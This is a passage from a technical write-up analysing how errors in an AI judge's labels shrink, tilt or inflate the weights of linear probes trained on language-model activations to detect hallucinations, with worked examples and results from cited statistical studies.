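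Most probes have many activations that take a continuous range of values, and then no logistic curve matches the judge-label probabilities everywhere. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, worked out what the fit converges to in that case. In a large sample, the fitted weights v and intercept a approach the values for which

E[ P(Y* = 1 | x) − σ(v·x + a) ] = 0

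E[ x_j · (P(Y* = 1 | x) − σ(v·x + a)) ] = 0, for every activation j

In words, the probe's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with each activation. Hjort calls the solution the "least false" parameter value because it brings the fitted curve as close as possible to the real one, on average over the training examples. The solution therefore depends on which examples the researcher collected. Hjort points out that two laboratories that study the same phenomenon but sample their inputs differently will estimate different parameters. This problem would disappear if the labels were true and the real curve were logistic, but it returns with a judge's labels. Two teams that probe the same layer with the same judge can then get different amounts of shrinkage because one of them used easier prompts.

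Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, each with a yes-or-no treatment and one normally distributed variable, both with a true weight of 1. A simulated annotator flipped 15% of the outcome labels at random. The fitted weight for the treatment was about 0.62. J is 0.70, and the weak-signal formula gives a weight of 0.69, since about 40% of the true labels are 1. The fitted weight is lower than the formula's, as expected with a moderately strong signal, but this is only one simulated dataset, and the weight has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

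Shrinkage is also hard to notice from the judge's labels alone. *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* (Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya, 2016) stresses that a logistic curve is almost straight between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If most examples lie in that range, the compressed curve looks like an ordinary logistic curve with smaller weights. In the first row of the table above, for example, a judge with 10% errors produces the same labels as a perfect judge would if the true probabilities were 0.42 and 0.58. Only examples whose true label is nearly certain can reveal the errors, because the judge still gives them mixed labels.

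### Why the direction usually survives

The least-squares and difference-in-means factors multiply the whole weight vector, so those two probes keep their direction exactly. For the logistic probe, the judge-label probability α + J·σ(w·x + b) depends on x only through w·x, so the judge adds no information about any other direction. But a logistic curve has the wrong shape to match this probability, and the probe might be able to reduce the misfit by putting weight on directions other than w.

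Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, found a condition that rules this out. For any other set of weights v, the average of v·x among examples with the same value of w·x must be a linear function of w·x. Their theorem covers a wide class of regressions. For a logistic probe with no penalty, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take a probe with any weights v. Replace each example's score v·x with the average of v·x over all examples that share its w·x.
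2. This averaging removes only variation that is unrelated to the judge's label, because the label depends on x only through w·x.
3. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing scores with their average cannot increase the expected loss.
4. Under the condition, the averaged score has the form k(w·x) + c. A probe with weights kw could have produced it.

For any weights v, some multiple of the true weights w fits the judge's labels at least as well. The best fit is therefore proportional to w, and only its length and intercept are wrong.

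Any elliptical distribution of activations, meaning one whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, as a Gaussian's are, satisfies the condition. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) proves a similar proportionality for Gaussian inputs. Two Gaussian classes with equal covariance also satisfy the condition, even though they form two separate clouds. This is because w·x contains all the information x has about the class, so examples with the same w·x have the same distribution in both classes, and a single linear relation holds for both.

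The same penalty can change the direction of a logistic probe's weights by different amounts depending on whether the probe is trained on the judge's labels or the true ones, because the penalty's influence depends on how much information the labels carry, and this differs between the two sets.

Without the right distribution, the direction of the weights can change even when the judge's errors are unrelated to the input. Suppose two independent activations are each equally likely to be −½ or +½, with true weights of 1 and 6 and an intercept of 0. The four combinations have true log-odds of 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. A judge with α = β = 10% compresses these to 1.96, 1.65, −1.65 and −1.96. A logistic probe can match all four values exactly with weights of 0.31 and 3.61. The first weight shrinks to 31% of its true value and the second to 60%, so their ratio changes from 1:6 to about 1:12.

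The weaker activation's weight shrinks more because the stronger activation always pushes the example to one of the flat ends of the curve, where the judge's errors hide most of the weaker one's effect. Li and Duan's condition fails here because the first activation alternates between −½ and +½ as w·x rises through its four values, when it should change linearly. The four combinations keep their ranking here, but with more activations a change in the weights' proportions can reorder examples. In either case, anyone who judges importance by the sizes of the weights would be misled.

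Small departures from the condition should matter less. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, proved for a related estimator that the bias in direction is small when the inputs are nearly elliptical. One can also check a particular layer without any labels: group the examples by the probe's score, and plot the average of other activations, or of the main principal components, against it. Curved or jagged plots are a warning that the judge may have changed the direction. (The check has to use the fitted score in place of the unknown w·x, so it is only a rough guide.)

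Some evidence comes from real data, though none from language models. Nagelkerke and Fidler (2015), in *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions*, took a study of oesophageal cancer with 200 patients and 776 controls and relabelled 67 random patients as controls. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression and a corrected one that allowed for missed cases. The ordinary weights for age, age squared, tobacco and alcohol were 69%, 68%, 71% and 59% of the corrected ones. The weights shrank by fairly close to a common factor, as the theory predicts for well-behaved inputs. The percentages probably exaggerate the shrinkage, since the corrected model estimated that 116 patients were mislabelled, when only 67 were.

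In their other example, which compared disease-causing strains of the Legionella bacterium with strains from the environment, the ordinary weights for four genetic markers were 31%, 100%, 71% and 80% of the corrected ones. The marker whose weight shrank most has a very skewed distribution, so the uneven shrinkage could be the kind of distortion that Li and Duan's condition excludes. But it may well be chance, because there were only 49 disease-causing strains, and the corrected weight of that marker was 0.61 with a standard error of 0.51.

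### Where the cut-off ends up

A probe with the right direction can still put the threshold between classes 0 and 1 in the wrong place. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) give an example in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. Class 0 makes up 90% of the data and class 1 the other 10%. Each class is a two-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance, and the means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so only the first coordinate distinguishes the classes. The best classifier predicts class 1 when that coordinate exceeds 1.10, and it is wrong 7.0% of the time. The researchers then flipped 30% of the training labels at random.

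They trained three classifiers on the result, including linear discriminant analysis. This method estimates the two class means, a shared covariance matrix and the class proportions, then uses them to calculate a linear rule that would be optimal if the classes were Gaussian. It suits this problem perfectly when the labels are true. With the flipped labels, its error stays above 7.0% however much data it gets. Cannings and his co-authors prove that its boundary ends up parallel to the best one but in the wrong position. In this example, their formula gives a cut-off of 2.02 instead of 1.10 and an error of 8.6%. The classifier then detects 16% of the true 1s, compared with 46% for the best rule. Always answering 0 would be wrong 10% of the time, so the label errors remove about half of the classifier's advantage over that strategy.

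The flipped labels also shrink its weight from 2 to 0.24, a factor of 0.12, compared with a J of 0.40 and a difference-in-means factor of 0.16. The extra shrinkage comes from the covariance matrix. Each judge-labelled group contains members of both classes, which increases its spread along the line between the means, and the method gives less weight to directions with more spread.

A logistic probe does no better. Solving Hjort's equations numerically for this example gives a weight of 0.24, a cut-off of about 2.05 and an error of 8.6%. The other two classifiers in the experiment, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine with a flexible kernel, can follow the bend in the judge-label curve. When both error rates are 30%, that curve crosses one half at the same point as the true curve, so with enough data these classifiers would find the right boundary. The linear methods miss it because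 they fit the whole curve with one slope, and most of the examples that determine the fit lie far from the crossing.

Lachenbruch showed in 1966 that if the two classes are equally common and the error rates are equal, the misfit is symmetric and linear discriminant analysis finds the right boundary. Cannings and colleagues argue that this robustness is the exception, because when one class is more common than the other, the cut-off is correct only for one particular distance between the class means.

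Unequal error rates move the crossing itself. The judge-label probability equals one half where the true probability is

(½ − α) / J

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on TRIVIA+, this is 0.40. When α is above one half, there is no crossing. GPT-5 mini had an α of 53% under the prompt for counting unsupported claims. If its errors were class-conditional, every answer, even a plainly correct one, would be more likely than not to get a judge label of 1. A perfect model of that judge with a cut-off at one half would flag every answer, though its scores would still rank them correctly.

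A difference-in-means probe has no intercept, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* puts it halfway between the projections of the two class means. Judge labels move both means, which shifts the halfway point by (PPV − NPV)/2 of the distance between the true means. At a prevalence of 47%, GPT-5 mini's error rates would put the cut-off 46% of the way from the true 0s to the true 1s, which is nearly right. At a prevalence of 5%, they would put it only 19% of the way, and the probe would flag far too many correct answers. Balancing the training set by judge label would not change this, because the shift depends only on PPV and NPV.

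## When the judge's errors change the direction of the probe

If a judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others, its error rates become functions of the activations, α(x) and β(x). The formula for a judge label of 1 keeps its form, but the error rates in it now vary from example to example:

P(Y* = 1 | x) = α(x) + (1 − α(x) − β(x)) · P(Y = 1 | x)

This is how an activation that tracks only hedging can earn a weight.

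For a least-squares probe, we can work out exactly what the errors add. The judge label is the true label plus the judge's error, Y* = Y + e, and least-squares slopes are linear in the labels, with or without a penalty on their squared length. So

slopes for Y* = slopes for Y + slopes for e

The last term is the probe you would get by training on the judge's errors. Under class-conditional noise, it is −(α + β) times the first term (if there are enough examples), so it shrinks the weights without changing their direction. Under input-dependent noise, it can point in any direction. A probe fitted to the judge's errors on a gold sample therefore gives a rough estimate of how far the main probe's direction has shifted.

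### A judge that over-flags hedged answers

Suppose that the activations contain two yes-or-no features. One is the concept, whether the answer is hallucinated, and the other is whether the wording is hedged. Each is present in half of the answers, and they are independent. The judge misses 5% of hallucinations regardless of wording. It wrongly flags 5% of correct answers in plain wording and 30% of correct answers in hedged wording. The chance of a judge label of 1 is then:

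| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 95% | 95% |
| Correct | 5% | 30% |

With true labels, a least-squares probe would give the concept a weight of 1 and hedging a weight of 0. With judge labels, each weight is the average difference the feature makes in this table. For the concept, that is the average of 0.90 and 0.65, or 0.775. For hedging, it is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125.

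Across all answers, α is 17.5% and β is 5%, so J is 0.775, and the concept's weight has shrunk by exactly that factor. But we can't infer the weight on hedging from those overall error rates.

A logistic probe trained on the same labels turns further toward hedging. Its weights are about 4.9 for the concept and 1.4 for hedging, so hedging gets 30% of the concept's weight, compared with 16% in the least-squares probe. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so it makes the step from 5% to 30% large.

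In this example, the activations represent the concept perfectly, so hedging never raises a correct answer's score above a hallucinated one's. In real activations, the concept usually varies by degree. Hedged wording raises the least-squares probe's score by 16% of the gap between a clearly correct answer and a clearly hallucinated one, which is enough to reorder many borderline cases.

The problem gets worse when the property is rare. If only 10% of answers are hallucinated, the concept's weight stays at 0.775, but the weight on hedging rises from 0.125 to 0.225, because there are more correct answers for the judge to wrongly flag.

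When hallucinations are rare, the probe can give hedging a weight even if the judge has no particular bias against hedging and only finds hedged answers harder to judge. Suppose its false positive and false negative rates are both 5% on plain answers and 30% on hedged ones. When half of the answers are hallucinated, the extra false positives and extra false negatives cancel, and hedging gets a weight of 0. When 10% are hallucinated, the extra false positives outnumber the extra false negatives, and hedging gets a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.65 for the concept.

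A weight on hedging doesn't prove that the judge is bad, though, because a probe trained on true labels could have one too. Language models may hedge more when they are unsure of the facts, which would make hedging useful to the probe if the activations show the concept imperfectly. You need true labels to find out how much of the weight comes from the judge.

### When the errors make the weights grow

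Input-dependent errors can also make the weights larger. Suppose the truth is probabilistic, with P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x), and the judge marks an example 1 whenever w·x is above 0. The judge uses the right direction but replaces gradual probabilities with a sharp cut-off, which makes its labels easier to predict from the activations than the true labels. A logistic probe can separate the judge's labels perfectly, so its weights grow without limit unless there is a penalty on their size.

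A less extreme case gives finite numbers. In the earlier example with a single yes-or-no activation, the property is present in 10% of one group and 90% of the other, so the true weight is 4.39. If the judge marks 2% of the first group and 98% of the second as having the property, regardless of which examples actually have it, the fitted weight is 7.78, or 1.77 times the true one.

Both of this judge's error rates are 11.6%, so J is 0.77. If its errors depended only on the true label, these error rates would shrink the weight to 65% of its true size. The same two-by-two table can therefore occur with a weight that is much too small or one that is much too large.

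A language-model judge might behave like this if it has no reference answer and labels answers by how plausible they sound. If the activations track the same plausibility, the probe can predict the judge's labels better than it could predict the truth, and its predictions will look more certain than they should. This possibility is inferred, and it seems that no one has measured it in a probe trained on a judge's labels.

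*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) simulates a milder case. Each simulated dataset has 10,000 people, 70% of them vaccinated, who are tested for the disease with an imperfect test. The test corresponds to the judge, and vaccination to a single activation whose logistic weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The true odds ratio was 0.1 or 0.2, where 1 would mean that the vaccine has no effect.

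When the test had no false positives but missed 2.5% of vaccinated cases and 7.5% of unvaccinated ones, the estimated odds ratio was typically 1.09 times the true one, so the vaccine looked weaker than it was. With the two miss rates swapped, it was 0.96 times the true one, and the vaccine looked stronger. But a false-positive rate of just 1% made the vaccine look weaker in every scenario, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.38. Only 2–5% of the vaccinated people had the disease, so a few false positives among the rest made a noticeable difference.

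The judge's errors therefore often shrink the probe's weights, but not always. False positives on a rare property shrink them a lot, while weights grow only when the errors are correlated with the signal itself. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* gives formulas for the bias from a given pattern of errors, including errors correlated with the inputs and with unobserved causes of the outcome. How often weights shrink in practice depends on which patterns of error real judges have.

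The formulas described the bias accurately both in simulations and in survey data on who receives food stamps, for which administrative records supplied the truth. They also show that the signs and relative sizes of coefficients are not safe once errors are correlated with the inputs. The least-squares equation shows why. A weight changes sign if the errors' slope on that activation is opposite to the true slope and larger. Class-conditional noise can't do this while J is positive, because the errors' slope is then always smaller than the true one. (Corrections that wrongly assumed such noise made the bias worse in every case that the paper examined.)

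### When the best classifier stays the same

Even if the weights are wrong, the probe's decisions may be right. Cannings and colleagues worked out when the best possible classifier for the judge's labels is also the best one for the true labels. Write p and p* for the probabilities of a true label of 1 and a judge label of 1 at a given x, and J(x) for 1 − α(x) − β(x). The formula at the start of this section can be rearranged as

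2p* − 1 = J(x)(2p − 1) − (β(x) − α(x))

The left side is positive when the judge is more likely to answer 1 than 0, and 2p − 1 is positive when the truth is more likely to be 1. The best classifier stays the same if the two always have the same sign. Their Theorem 1 guarantees this if, at essentially every x where p is not exactly one half,

α(x) + β(x) < 1 and (β(x) − α(x)) / [(2p − 1) · J(x)] < 1

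In words, the judge must do better than guessing on every kind of example, and any bias towards the less likely answer must be too small to outweigh the evidence for the more likely one. The condition is strict for borderline examples, where 2p − 1 is close to zero, and lenient for clear ones. Where the truth is certain, the judge only has to be right more than half the time. The requirement on bias is always met if the two error rates are equal at every x, even if they vary between examples.

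The judge that over-flags hedged answers meets the condition in the two-feature example, where every answer is clearly hallucinated or clearly correct. The best classifier for its labels uses only the concept. Both probes still put weight on hedging, which the theorem doesn't rule out because its guarantee covers decisions but not weights.

The same judge fails on borderline answers. If a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being hallucinated, the judge has a 56% chance of labeling it 1 (0.30 + 0.65 × 0.4). A perfect model of the judge would flag hedged answers when their true probability of being hallucinated is at least 0.31, but plain answers only when it is at least 0.50.

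The ranking can be wrong even when every decision is right. A hedged answer with a 30% chance of being hallucinated gets a judge-label probability of 0.495, while a plain answer with a 45% chance gets 0.455. Both probabilities are below one half, as they should be, but the hedged answer wrongly ranks higher. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the AUC, which depends on the ranking.

The second part of the theorem limits the damage for classifiers that are less than perfect. A classifier's excess error is how much more often it is wrong than the best possible classifier. If α(x) + β(x) is never more than s, and the ratio in the condition is never more than r, with both below 1, then

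excess error on true labels ≤ excess error on judge labels / [(1 − s)(1 − r)]

In the two-feature example, s is 0.35 and r is 0.385, so the multiplier is 2.5. If a classifier's error rate on the judge's labels is within one percentage point of the best possible, its error rate on the true labels is within 2.5 points of the best possible.

The condition helps a linear probe only if the probe gets close to the best classifier for the judge's labels. The probe may fail to, because the judge's errors can make the boundary curved or the probe can put its cut-off in the wrong place. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The judge with the sharp cut-off violates it, since α(x) + β(x) = 1 everywhere, but the best classifier for that judge's labels is still the right one.

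### How real judges lean

Researchers have found input-dependent errors in several real judges, though mostly outside probing. The hedged answers that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged on TruthfulQA are the closest match to the worked example. The two-pass filter that Fujikawa and Sato applied to their labels may also add a selection effect. It removed about 3% of the training answers on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, but 18–24% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The dropped answers are probably borderline, so the detectors were trained on fewer of the cases where the judge's tendencies matter most.

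They also scored the detectors against the labels of their second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, without retraining them. Every method's average AUC was 0.013–0.024 lower than under GPT-5 mini's labels. The last-token probe fell from 0.858 to 0.841, and the max-pooling detector, their own method, from 0.897 to 0.879. When Sonnet could also search the web for the answers that were hardest to settle, the two scores were 0.842 and 0.883.

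The drop was much larger on BioASQ, where the judges disagreed about partly correct lists. Every method lost 0.04–0.06 there, while no method's average loss on the other benchmarks exceeded 0.014. This would be expected if the detectors had learned GPT-5 mini's stricter treatment of lists. But random mistakes by Sonnet would also lower the scores, and the two judges agreed on only 88–92% of BioASQ answers, compared with 98–100% on TriviaQA. A more direct test would be to train one probe on each judge's labels and measure the angle between the two weight vectors, which would show whether the judges lead to different directions, though not which direction is closer to the truth.

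Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modelled the gaps between six language-model judges and human raters. The data were ratings of 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, which tests a range of abilities, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers. In their model, each response has a hidden score that represents human preference, and the judge uses a shifted version of it:

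judge's score = s · (human score) + g · (features of the response)

Both scores are log-odds. The features, which include length, tone and formatting, are standardised, so each entry of g is the change in the judge's log-odds when the corresponding feature rises by one standard deviation and the human score stays the same.

All six judges were harsher on longer responses than the human raters were. On BigGen Bench, the coefficients for length ran from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano, so one standard deviation of extra length cut the odds of a higher rating by about a third to slightly more than half. The judges also gave less credit than humans for positive sentiment, with coefficients between −0.12 and −0.31. On Chatbot Arena, they gave less credit than humans for creative and engaging answers and more for bold text.

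The finding on length contradicts the common view that language-model judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to their comparing individual responses, where earlier work compared averages for whole systems. They also warn that their coefficients describe associations, not causes. They found no significant gaps for technical questions on Chatbot Arena, though the sample was small. These are also ratings of quality, which leave more room for taste than judgements of whether a citation exists.

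Suppose that, in their model, the human score is w·x and that length and tone are also linear functions of the activations x. The judge's log-odds are then linear in x too, with weights equal to s·w plus a term for the judge's habits. A logistic probe would fit the judge's labels perfectly and still point in the wrong direction, and the quality of the fit would not reveal the error. If s is above 1, the part of the weights that represents human preference is also too long, as with the sharp cut-off.

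The six judges had largely the same biases, so a majority vote among them would do little to remove those biases, because voting only cancels errors that differ from judge to judge.

The clearest example of a changed sign comes from social science. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 to label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews by hand. For each of 19 themes, they regressed the models' errors on characteristics of the person interviewed, such as refugee status, sex and education. The language models' errors were related to these characteristics for many themes, while the errors of small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels were related to them for only one.

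They then regressed the labels on refugee status and on whether the eldest child was a boy. For low educational ambition, the coefficient on refugee status was positive and statistically significant with the experts' labels, but negative and not significant with ChatGPT's. The coefficient on the eldest child being a boy was negative and not significant with the experts' labels, but positive and significant with ChatGPT's. Both signs changed even though ChatGPT's labels were about 91% accurate overall.

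The arithmetic is the same as in a least-squares probe, with refugee status in place of an activation. The models are old, the transcripts were machine translations, and the researchers picked this theme as an illustration, so the result is little evidence of how often a current judge would reverse a sign.

### What noisy training labels did to a detector

Chen and colleagues measured how different kinds of label error affect a trained hallucination detector. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on TRIVIA+ with clean labels and with four noisy sets, and tested each version on clean labels. One noisy set came from a language-model judge. Two came from real disagreements among the human annotators. The first of these used the dissenting labels of randomly chosen annotators, and the second used dissenting labels picked at random from all the annotators. They made the last set by flipping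 labels at random.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four noisy sets lowered F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, by 0.020–0.032. According to the paper's introduction, input-dependent noise hinders detection significantly, unlike random noise, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two. How they compare also depends on the measure. Random flips lowered F1 slightly more than the other three sets did, but they did not lower accuracy, while the other three sets lowered it by 2.6 to 4.3 points.

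The amounts of noise may also have differed. The paper gives the noise level as 15% throughout, but the judge was 74.9% accurate on TRIVIA+, which would mean about 25% of its labels there were wrong.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of text classification that supports the contrast. In it, Zhu and colleagues found that BERT, an older language model, coped well with random label errors but poorly with errors from automatic labelling rules.

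Neither experiment involved a linear probe. Fine-tuning changes the model's representation, and the classifier can learn a curved boundary, so it may avoid some errors that a probe would make and learn some patterns in the judge's labels that a probe could not express. F1 and accuracy also measure a classifier's decisions rather than its weights. In the two-feature example, the probe trained on judge labels would classify every answer correctly, with an F1 of 1, and still give hedging a weight it should not have.

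## More activation dimensions than labelled examples

The results so far describe what a probe's weights converge to when labelled examples far outnumber activation dimensions. Probes on language models are often trained on too few examples for that. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activation dimensions per token at each layer, and a researcher who pays for judge labels may have only 5,000 labels. A probe can then fit the judge's individual mistakes, which can make its weight vector longer overall while shrinking the part that carries the signal.

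### When a probe can fit any labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points a linear boundary can reproduce. Suppose that every label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the activations, and that no more than d of the points lie on any one hyperplane. The chance that some choice of w and b gets all n labels right is then

P(separable) = P(at most d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses)

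With one activation and three examples, a single cut-off can reproduce six of the eight possible labellings, or 3/4 of them. It cannot reproduce the two in which the middle example has a different label from both its neighbours.

The number of heads is usually close to n/2, so the chance drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n passes 2d. With 4,096 activations, the chance is 98.5% for 8,000 examples and about 1% for 8,400. With 5,000 examples, we expect 2,500 heads, and 4,096 would be 45 standard deviations above that. An unpenalised probe can therefore reproduce purely random labels, as well as every mistake a judge makes.

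Judge labels depend on the activations, which makes them easier to separate than random labels. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) derived the threshold of d/n above which the data become separable, assuming Gaussian activations and labels that follow a logistic curve. With no signal and balanced classes, the threshold is 1/2, as Cover found. A stronger signal or unequal classes lower it. If 90% of the labels are 0 and there is no signal, the threshold is 0.255, so a probe with 4,096 activations can separate random labels on up to about 16,000 examples.

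*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical activations and to many other models of a yes-or-no outcome, so it also applies to a judge's compressed curve. As an example, we use two equally common classes and true log-odds with a variance of 5, which puts most true probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Solving the formula numerically gives a threshold of 0.33 for true labels and 0.40 for a judge with α = β = 10%. With 4,096 activation dimensions, the largest separable dataset shrinks from about 12,600 examples to about 10,100. The judge's errors therefore make perfect separation harder, but 5,000 examples are still far too few to prevent it.

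Correlations between activations don't help either, unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others. Even if most of a layer's variance lies in a few directions, an unpenalised probe can use the others by giving them very large weights.

### Weights that are infinite or too long

If some w and b predict every training label correctly, scaling them up always makes every label more probable, so no finite weights fit best. The length of the returned weight vector then depends on when the solver stopped. The attenuation factor has no meaning here, because true labels on the same 5,000 examples would also give infinite weights.

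The direction of the weights does converge. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. A mislabelled example usually lies among examples of the other class, so the boundary has to tilt to put it on the side that matches its label, and the example tends to end up close to the boundary. The judge's mistakes can therefore influence the direction more than an equal number of correct labels.

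With somewhat more examples, the weights become finite but are still too large. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 activations, correct labels and the same signal variance of 5. The fitted weights centred on 1.5 times their true values. With ten examples per activation instead of five, the factor was 1.17. Textbooks often treat either ratio as safe. The excess grows without limit as d/n approaches the threshold, because chance patterns in the training data help the probe separate the classes and make the fitted curve too steep.

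Even with perfect labels, chance also changes the direction of the fitted weights. In a simulation with five examples per activation, fitted weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by classical theory. For uncorrelated activations of equal variance, Sur and Candès's results imply an angle between the fitted and true weights of about 32° at five examples per activation and 22° at ten.

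In a large sample, a judge with α = β = 10% would shrink the weights in this example to 61% of their true values. With five examples per activation, the overstatement partly offsets this shrinkage. Sur and Candès found that the overstatement gets smaller as the signal weakens, so for the judge's labels the factor should be between 1 and 1.5, and the weights should centre on 61–92% of their true values. That is closer to the truth than the large-sample theory predicts. But the attenuation factor, which divides these weights by the weights from true labels, is below 61%, because true labels would have given weights of 150% of their true values.

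Sur and Candès also propose a correction, but it does not apply to separable data, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out. Guerrier, Karemera and colleagues (2020) tackle small samples and wrong labels together in *A General Approach for Simulation-Based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings*. They guess the true weights, simulate mislabelled data from that guess, refit the model, and adjust the guess until the simulated fit matches the real one. Their theory usually requires d/n to approach zero as the data grow, whereas d/n here is 4,096/5,000.

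### What a penalty does to noisy weights

A penalty on the squared length of w keeps the weights finite, and it matters more when labels are wrong. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024) show why in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*. They analyse a least-squares probe without an intercept, trained on two Gaussian classes with class-conditional label noise, as d and n grow in a fixed ratio.

The fitted weights consist of a part along the true direction and a random part that comes from fitting chance patterns. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the part along the true direction is multiplied by 1 − 2e, as in the large-sample result. This factor equals J when the classes are equally common. The random part grows, because wrong labels give the probe more noise to fit.

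The table below applies their formulas to 4,096 activations, 5,000 examples and two equally common classes, which the best possible classifier would tell apart with 97.7% accuracy. The training loss is the mean squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 or 10 times the squared length of w. Lengths are relative to that of a probe trained on the true labels with the same penalty.

| Wrong labels | Part along true direction | Total length, weak penalty | Accuracy, weak penalty | Total length, strong penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
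|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.30 | 79% | 0.87 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.49 | 70% | 0.75 | 93% |

With the weak penalty, the judge's errors make the weight vector w up to 49% longer, even though its useful part shrinks exactly as expected. Someone who measured only the length of w would wrongly conclude that the errors had strengthened the probe.

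Using the weak penalty instead of the strong one lowers accuracy by 6 points when the labels are right and by 23 points when 20% are wrong, so noisy labels require a stronger penalty. A researcher who tunes the penalty well will therefore get shorter weights both from the label errors themselves and from the stronger penalty. The length alone doesn't show how much of the shortening came from each.

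El Firdoussi and Seddik also tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with 1,600 reviews and 400 text features. Flipping about a third of the labels lowered accuracy from 79–84% to 73–80%, depending on the product category, even with the best penalty. A standard correction, which reweights the loss so that its average matches the loss on true labels, lowered accuracy by another 1 to 1.5 points. This correction restores the part of the weights along the true direction but enlarges the random part. Their own version chooses the reweighting that maximises predicted accuracy, and reached 76–82%.

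Many researchers leave the penalty at the default of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) and *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) both describe logistic probes on language models with its default setting, C = 1. The software minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the losses on all examples)

so a larger C means a weaker penalty. C = 1 is not a fixed amount of penalty, though. Doubling the number of examples halves its strength relative to the loss, and multiplying every activation by 10 weakens it by a factor of 100.

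### Random flips on frozen image features

The most direct experiment on this problem uses image networks. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) froze three networks trained on ImageNet and fitted logistic probes to their final features. The probes sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Wang and Zhang replaced 20% or 40% of the labels on 5,000 training images with a random wrong class, then tested the probes on 10,000 images with correct labels.

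A rank sweep tested which directions the probes used to fit the flipped labels. The principal components of the features were computed without the labels, and probes were trained with C = 1 on different numbers of the leading components. In a separate test, probes were trained on 4,000 images with flipped labels, and 1,000 images with correct labels were used to choose the penalty or the number of components.

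| Network (features) | True labels, C = 1 | 40% flipped, C = 1 | 40% flipped, best rank | 40% flipped, all features, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (512) | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 (512) | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (1,280) | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |

EfficientNet-B0 lost almost 40 points with the default penalty, and keeping about 60 of its 1,280 components recovered 36 of them. That recovery is slightly overstated, because Wang and Zhang chose the rank by test accuracy. Tuning the penalty on all the features did better still, with fewer training images and without using the test set to choose the penalty. Tuning the penalty alone also beat tuning penalty and rank together for every network and noise level, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend the rank sweep for diagnosis and ordinary penalty tuning for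 use in practice.

With 40% of labels replaced evenly across nine wrong classes, the right class still has 60% of the labels and each wrong class only 4.4%, so the best classifier doesn't change. A probe trained on unlimited data should have lost little accuracy, so most of the drop must come from the probe fitting individual flipped labels in a limited sample.

The probes did this in the later principal components, which carried plenty of variation but hardly any difference between the class averages. In all three networks, the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages, while the first 60 contained only 59–73% of the total variance. Random projections to the same number of dimensions recovered roughly 40–75% of the accuracy that principal components did, so part of the benefit comes from having fewer dimensions and the rest from keeping the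 right ones. With true labels, the probes did best with all or nearly all of their features.

The size of the effect depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dropping components didn't help at 20% noise and raised accuracy by only 1.7 points at 40%. Wang and Zhang tested only image networks, with synthetic flips and three random seeds, and did not report the lengths of the weights. A judge's errors are also less evenly spread than the synthetic flips, so Wang and Zhang's accuracies do not transfer directly to a judge-labelled probe on a language model.

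### Evidence from language models

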